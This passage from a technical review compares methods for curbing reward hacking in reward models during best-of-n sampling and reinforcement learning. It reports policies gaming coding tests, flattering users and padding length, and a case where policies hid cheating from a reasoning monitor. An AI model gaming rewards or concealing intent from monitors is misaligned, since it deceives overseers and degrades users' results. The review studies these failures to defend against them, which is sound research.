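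The fine-tuning baselines were also weak. Both trained small add-on weights, with the reward head frozen, on the same 157 benchmark pairs plus either 471 or 785 general preference pairs. The version with more general pairs did better even on the chosen patterns, although it saw no additional examples of them. It trained for about 50% more steps, so the shorter run may have stopped too early. Neither baseline searched for new failures, so the experiment doesn't show that HARVE beats adversarial training methods such as Adv-RM or REFORM. The team also didn't test the edited reward models in best-of-n sampling or policy training.

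### Would best-of-n ever sample these failures?

A successful attack proves that a reward model overrates at least one answer, provided the answer really is worse. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model has no such errors, because even 131,000 attempts cover a tiny fraction of the texts that could follow a prompt. Good benchmark results don't rule out these errors either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above GPT-5's answers, although random gibberish almost never scores that high.

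The effect of an overrated text on best-of-n also depends on how often the policy would write it. In the error measure that Huang and colleagues use, even a huge error adds almost nothing if the policy almost never writes the text. Fooling the ordinary reward model takes about 68 simple edits. If a policy makes typos independently, at a rate of one per thousand words, the chance of 68 typos in a 300-word answer is less than 1 in 10¹³⁰, so even 60,000 samples would almost certainly not include such an answer.

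Real mistakes are not independent, since a policy that starts to ramble often continues. Weak policies and high sampling temperatures therefore produce strange text far more often than this calculation implies. Even so, most of the texts these searches find, like Adv-RM's attacks, would be very rare in ordinary batches. The small policy gains above are consistent with the idea that training on strange failures also corrects milder ones.

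The errors in RewardHackBench are closer to those that would appear in best-of-n sampling. GPT-5-mini wrote the benchmark's legal errors on request, but policies often drop caveats or leave out part of a rule without being asked. If a policy omits an important caveat in 5% of its answers, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one such answer. The benchmark doesn't measure how often policies make each error, but developers could count them in answers sampled from their own policy.

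Checking a random sample of prompts can also give an upper bound on the failure rate, which an attack can't do. If people checked the best-of-512 picks for 300 randomly chosen prompts and found no badly overrated answers, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. That bound would apply only to the same policy, the same value of n and similar prompts.

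## Training a policy against the improved reward model

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times likelier, but reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update builds on the last. Suppose the policy writes an odd but high-scoring answer once in a million draws. If every update doubled the odds of that answer, the policy would write it about half the time after 20 updates. A reward model error too rare to matter in best-of-n at n = 512 can therefore ruin a training run.

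Training also moves the policy away from the kinds of answers the reward model learned from. Reward hacking gets worse as that distance grows (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### PET without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train policies on the Reddit summaries. They tried the ordinary reward model and PET's, each with and without a KL penalty. Every run made one pass through the data, and the same judge as before compared the policies' summaries with human ones.

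| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Training on the ordinary reward model without a penalty pushed the win rate far below the supervised policy's 25.6%, while training on PET's raised it by 15 points. If the judge saw about 500 posts, the 33.6-point gap is more than 13 times its standard error. A second PET run did slightly better, at 42.0%. This is PET's strongest evidence of robustness to reward hacking, because the ordinary reward model failed here but not in the best-of-n test.

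The policy also moved much further than best-of-n could take it. PET's fine-tuning used n = 64, which corresponds to a divergence of 3.2 nats under the best-of-n formula. Reaching the policy's 114 nats would require an n of about 10⁵⁰. This comparison overstates the difference in optimization pressure, because reinforcement learning moves the policy further in KL than best-of-n does for a similar effect. Even so, late in training PET's reward model must have been scoring answers quite unlike the best-of-n answers it was trained on.

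Peak quality hardly changed. PET without a KL penalty beat the ordinary reward model with one by 0.6 points, or 0.9 points averaged over two random seeds, which is well within the noise. PET's reward model had already reached 39.2% with best-of-64 and no policy training. A developer with a well-chosen KL penalty would therefore gain little on this task. PET removes the need to choose the penalty's weight but adds its own settings.

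The table also shows only where each run ended. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model may have passed through 40% before falling to 7.2%, in which case stopping early would have worked as well. PET's policy drifted less in a single pass, so it may just have been declining more slowly. With no penalty, the ideal policy would write only the highest-scoring text for each prompt, and a long enough run would approach whatever errors the reward model still has. Win rates at several points in training would show whether PET's policy had levelled off or was already declining.

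The drop to 36.0% with both PET and a KL penalty is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that the penalty excludes good policies far from the reference policy. But PPO with the ordinary reward model reached a 40.2% policy only 9.2 nats away, so good policies exist nearby too. PPO didn't reach one with PET's reward model, even though that model had ranked nearby candidates better in the best-of-n test. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due entirely to chance.

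### Other methods and film reviews

Xu and colleagues also compared PET's policy directly with policies from other methods. RPO is Liu and colleagues' KL-penalised method, which has an objective similar to PET's, and χPO is a version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty. In the table, "PET's policy" is the one trained by PPO without a KL penalty.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Win rate of PET's policy against it | The same, mean of two seeds | Positive sentiment on IMDB |
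|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 25.6% | 72.0% | | 89.6% |
| Best-of-64, ordinary reward model | 32.0% | 61.6% | | 90.7% |
| PPO with KL penalty, ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 95.0% |
| RPO | 34.0% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| χPO | 39.2% | 52.8% | 55.0% | 92.8% |
| PET's policy | 40.8% | | | 98.3% |

PET's policy clearly beat most of these opponents but only drew with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

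On IMDB, the policy continues film reviews from their opening words. The same language model labelled the preference pairs and scored the results, so its score is the true reward. DPO scored 95.0% on both seeds. PET scored 98.3% on one seed, but its mean over two seeds was 96.1% ± 2.2, so it scored about 93.9% on the other, below DPO.

The IMDB experiment also provides little evidence about robustness, because Xu and colleagues report no IMDB run that used the ordinary reward model without a penalty. The measure is narrow too, since a policy could score highly by repeating "wonderful" in every sentence, and PET's policy had no KL penalty to keep its text natural.

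All this evidence comes from models with 1 billion parameters, two tasks and at most two seeds. Xu and colleagues also trained the reward model against best-of-n but tested it against PPO. PPO's success without a penalty suggests that PET corrected a general flaw in the reward model, likely the bias towards long answers, which PET reduced. Adv-RM's longer training runs, which used larger models, are independent evidence that adversarial training can delay reward hacking.

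### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

PET and Adv-RM both finish training the reward model before policy training begins. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that high accuracy on fixed data doesn't ensure that the reward model's scores stay informative during policy training, because it then has to distinguish between the policy's newest answers to the same prompt.

One remedy for reward hacking is to retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold-standard reward model. Hacking decreased from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and hacking never disappeared. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

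Other methods update the reward model within a single run. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model trains on that group. The improved reward model then scores the same answers, and the policy trains on those scores.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy against an improved reward model on mathematics problems with known answers. It starts with a reward model that reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. It combines this model with a program that extracts the solution's final answer and compares it with the reference. When the program accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it rejects 37% of correct solutions, mostly because of unusual formatting.

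In each training step, the policy first writes 16 solutions to each question, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The reward model then trains on one pair of solutions per question, learning to prefer a solution that the checking program accepted over a copy that another language model rewrote to reach a wrong answer. The pair is used only if the program rejects the copy.

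Using the policy's own rejected solutions as the bad examples would be simpler, but many labels would be wrong, because 28% of the solutions the checking program rejected in Hong and colleagues' test were correct. The drawback of using rewritten solutions is that Cooper never directly labels the policy's latest exploit as bad. Cooper can correct that exploit only if what the reward model learns from other wrong solutions also applies to it.

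With a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. With Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
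|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The averages here are calculated from the published benchmark scores, because the printed average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model doesn't match them. Qwen's final MATH-500 score with that reward model was 29.7%, which suggests that the collapse continued well past step 120.

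Cooper avoided the fixed reward model's severe failure, but comparing it with the checking program alone is more useful, because any developer who can run Cooper already has that program. Cooper beat the program by about half a point on each model, which is a small gain for training a second model throughout.

Cooper's reward model kept an accuracy of about 89.7% on a standard test, varying by less than 0.5 points. The fixed reward model started from the same model and had nearly the same accuracy, 89.4%, but it collapsed under optimisation and Cooper's did not.

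### A detector trained against an attacker

The Auditor, the exploit detector in Adversarial Reward Auditing, trains against a second policy called the Hacker, which learns to write high-scoring answers that the Auditor fails to flag. Apart from a KL penalty, the Hacker's reward is

r(x, y) + 0.5 log A(x, y),

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. An estimate of 0.9 costs the Hacker 0.05 points and an estimate of 0.1 costs it 1.15.

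The Auditor trains on preferred answers from the human data, labeled as genuine, and on the Hacker's answers, labeled as exploits. It also trains on past exploits that it misclassified as genuine, so that it doesn't forget them. After a warm-up, it updates only while the Hacker is succeeding, because an unbeatable Auditor would give the Hacker nothing to learn from.

Training of the real policy comes afterwards, with a reward of

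r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ,

where γ is 2 for flattery and length and 3 for coding. In a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a typical genuine answer keeps a reward of about 0.72 and a typical exploit only about 0.04. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

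The formula works only for positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 gives −0.08, which would reward the policy for an exploit.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports these results for its three kinds of hacking.

| Behaviour | Ordinary PPO | With an Auditor for that behaviour | With an Auditor for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's disagreement | 72.4% | 38.4% | 39.2% |
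| Average length of answer | 347 tokens | 162 tokens | 165 tokens |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 61.3% | 19.6% | 21.4% |

An Auditor also helped, though less, with behaviours missing from its training. One trained only on flattery cut the gaming of coding tests to 48.2%. Hacking transferred between behaviours too. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests, with no reward for flattery, gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% for the supervised model.

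The paper contrasts the Auditor with retraining the reward model, which it calls a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor also stops learning before policy training begins, to keep the reward stable, so it is a one-time fix too, though trained against a stronger opponent. At the chosen settings it misses 5% to 9% of exploits, and a policy that trains for long enough could learn to produce only the exploits it misses.

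### Penalties written during training

Dynalize keeps changing the reward while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the original reward model and subtract from its score penalties that a language model writes in plain words.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, and sees which ones the training is reinforcing.
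2. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. If the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts, the model describes it as a new penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every training answer against the current list of penalties.
4. The reward becomes the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

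They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
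| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising as quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Penalties raised both peak and final quality, which PET did not clearly do, and reduced the decline from the peak by about 60%.

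Part of the counselling gain comes from many of the penalties targeting something the benchmark scores directly. One of its five scores rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, and that score improved most. On the average of the other four, the penalised policy scored 3.89 late in training and the unpenalised one 3.60. The unpenalised policy had peaked at 3.79, so the gain over stopping its training early is fairly small on these four scores.

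Baldo and colleagues used the counselling exploits that Dynalize had found to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the better answer triggered no penalties and already had a high score, while the worse one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

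A new policy hacked the retrained reward model too. Quality rose and then fell as before, and most of the exploits were new. Correcting the known failures evidently left many others in the reward model.

This result raises doubts about Adv-RM and REFORM, which rely on the same kind of repair, but it doesn't refute them. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, on exploits from ordinary training, and tested neither method. Adv-RM's attacker also produces much stranger failures, and training on those may help the reward model generalize more broadly. Still, a reward model that now handles every failure in its training set may not be safe.

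Dynalize requires a language model to check every training answer, and it can react to an exploit only after the exploit has become common enough to show up in a sample of 32.

### Exploits that the policy and the reward model share

All these methods face the objection that changing the reward removes only the exploits that are detected, and that penalising these favours the undetected ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other with no outside reference can settle on shared shortcuts. Training would then look stable, with rising scores and no alarms, while true quality fell.

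Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this from an experiment on coding tasks, in which a monitor checked the policy's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well at first, but once it became part of the training reward, policies learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and kept cheating.

The usual response is to tie the reward to something the policy can't influence. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a network learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from real ones, and the policy earns extra reward for sequences that pass as real. The real music stays fixed even as the network changes with the policy. Cooper relies on the checking program for this purpose, and the Auditor relies on answers that people preferred.

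Such a reference doesn't protect against flaws it doesn't cover. Cooper's program checks only final answers, so a policy that reached the right number through invented steps would pass, and its solutions would be used as good examples for the reward model. Human-preferred answers contain human biases, so if labellers liked flattery, flattering answers would count as genuine in the Auditor's training.

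Wang and colleagues' second reply is competition, in which the evaluator trains specifically against the policy's exploits. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, the Hacker receives more reward for exploits that the Auditor misses, so it is trained to find them. The method therefore handles the objection better than Cooper or Dynalize, at least until the Auditor stops learning.

Dynalize has no such opponent, and its policy gets a higher reward if it replaces a penalised habit with one that the judge doesn't recognise. The rising benchmark scores suggest that no hidden exploit did serious harm in 200 steps. But language models also judge both benchmarks, and they may miss the same problems as the model that writes the penalties.

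In the coding tasks of *Countdown-Code* (2026), the experimenters know the true reward and can tell when a policy has cheated. When they applied a fixed penalty for each detected cheat, true reward recovered and kept improving. But every remedy they tried needed some access to the true reward or to the record of cheating, and developers rarely have either for open-ended questions. The objection therefore remains strongest for the tasks where reward models are most needed. People could test it by reading a random sample of the final policy's highest-scoring answers without knowing which penalties or detectors were used in training.

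### Which methods could serve best-of-n

When a system uses best-of-n to answer users, the policy never changes. The reward model doesn't have to keep up with new behaviour, so there is little reason to update it continuously. A method should be judged by whether it scores a fixed policy's candidates better.

Cooper's reward model can't help with most users' questions because it needs a reference answer. It could be useful when developers run best-of-n on questions with known answers to collect training data. The checking program alone would reject more than a third of the correct solutions, and the reward model could recover many of them.

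The Auditor would transfer more easily. After developers shifted the scores to make them all positive, the system would multiply each candidate's score by A^γ and return the candidate with the highest result. In the example about the Moon's phases, if the Auditor gives the overrated answer D a 50% chance of being genuine and the correct answer A a 90% chance, then with γ = 2, D's score falls from 1.9 to 0.48 and A's from 1.2 to 0.97, so the system returns A. This adds little computation per candidate because the Auditor is small and uses activations that the reward model already computes. Developers should probably also train the Auditor on high-scoring best-of-n picks, since the base policy may very rarely write many of the Hacker's exploits.

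Dynalize could work with a list of penalties that developers prepare once. A language model would compare best-of-64 picks with random answers from the same policy and describe any bad habits that are more common among the picks. Checking all 64 candidates for every user would take a lot of compute, but checking only the five highest-scoring ones would take much less and still catch many of the same errors. Some penalties, such as one for starting with "Okay", would be unnecessary, because few of the policy's replies began that way before training and best-of-n can't spread a habit through the policy as training does.

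*IR³* (2026) already combines the two ideas. It splits a reward into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects hacking. It then subtracts the hacking part from the quality part and uses the result to pick the best of several candidates for fine-tuning.

When developers repeatedly fine-tune on the best-of-n picks, the policy changes, and a fixed reward model can again become less accurate on its outputs. Filtering the picks before each round may be the easiest protection. In *Countdown-Code*, removing every example of cheating from the supervised training data kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning.
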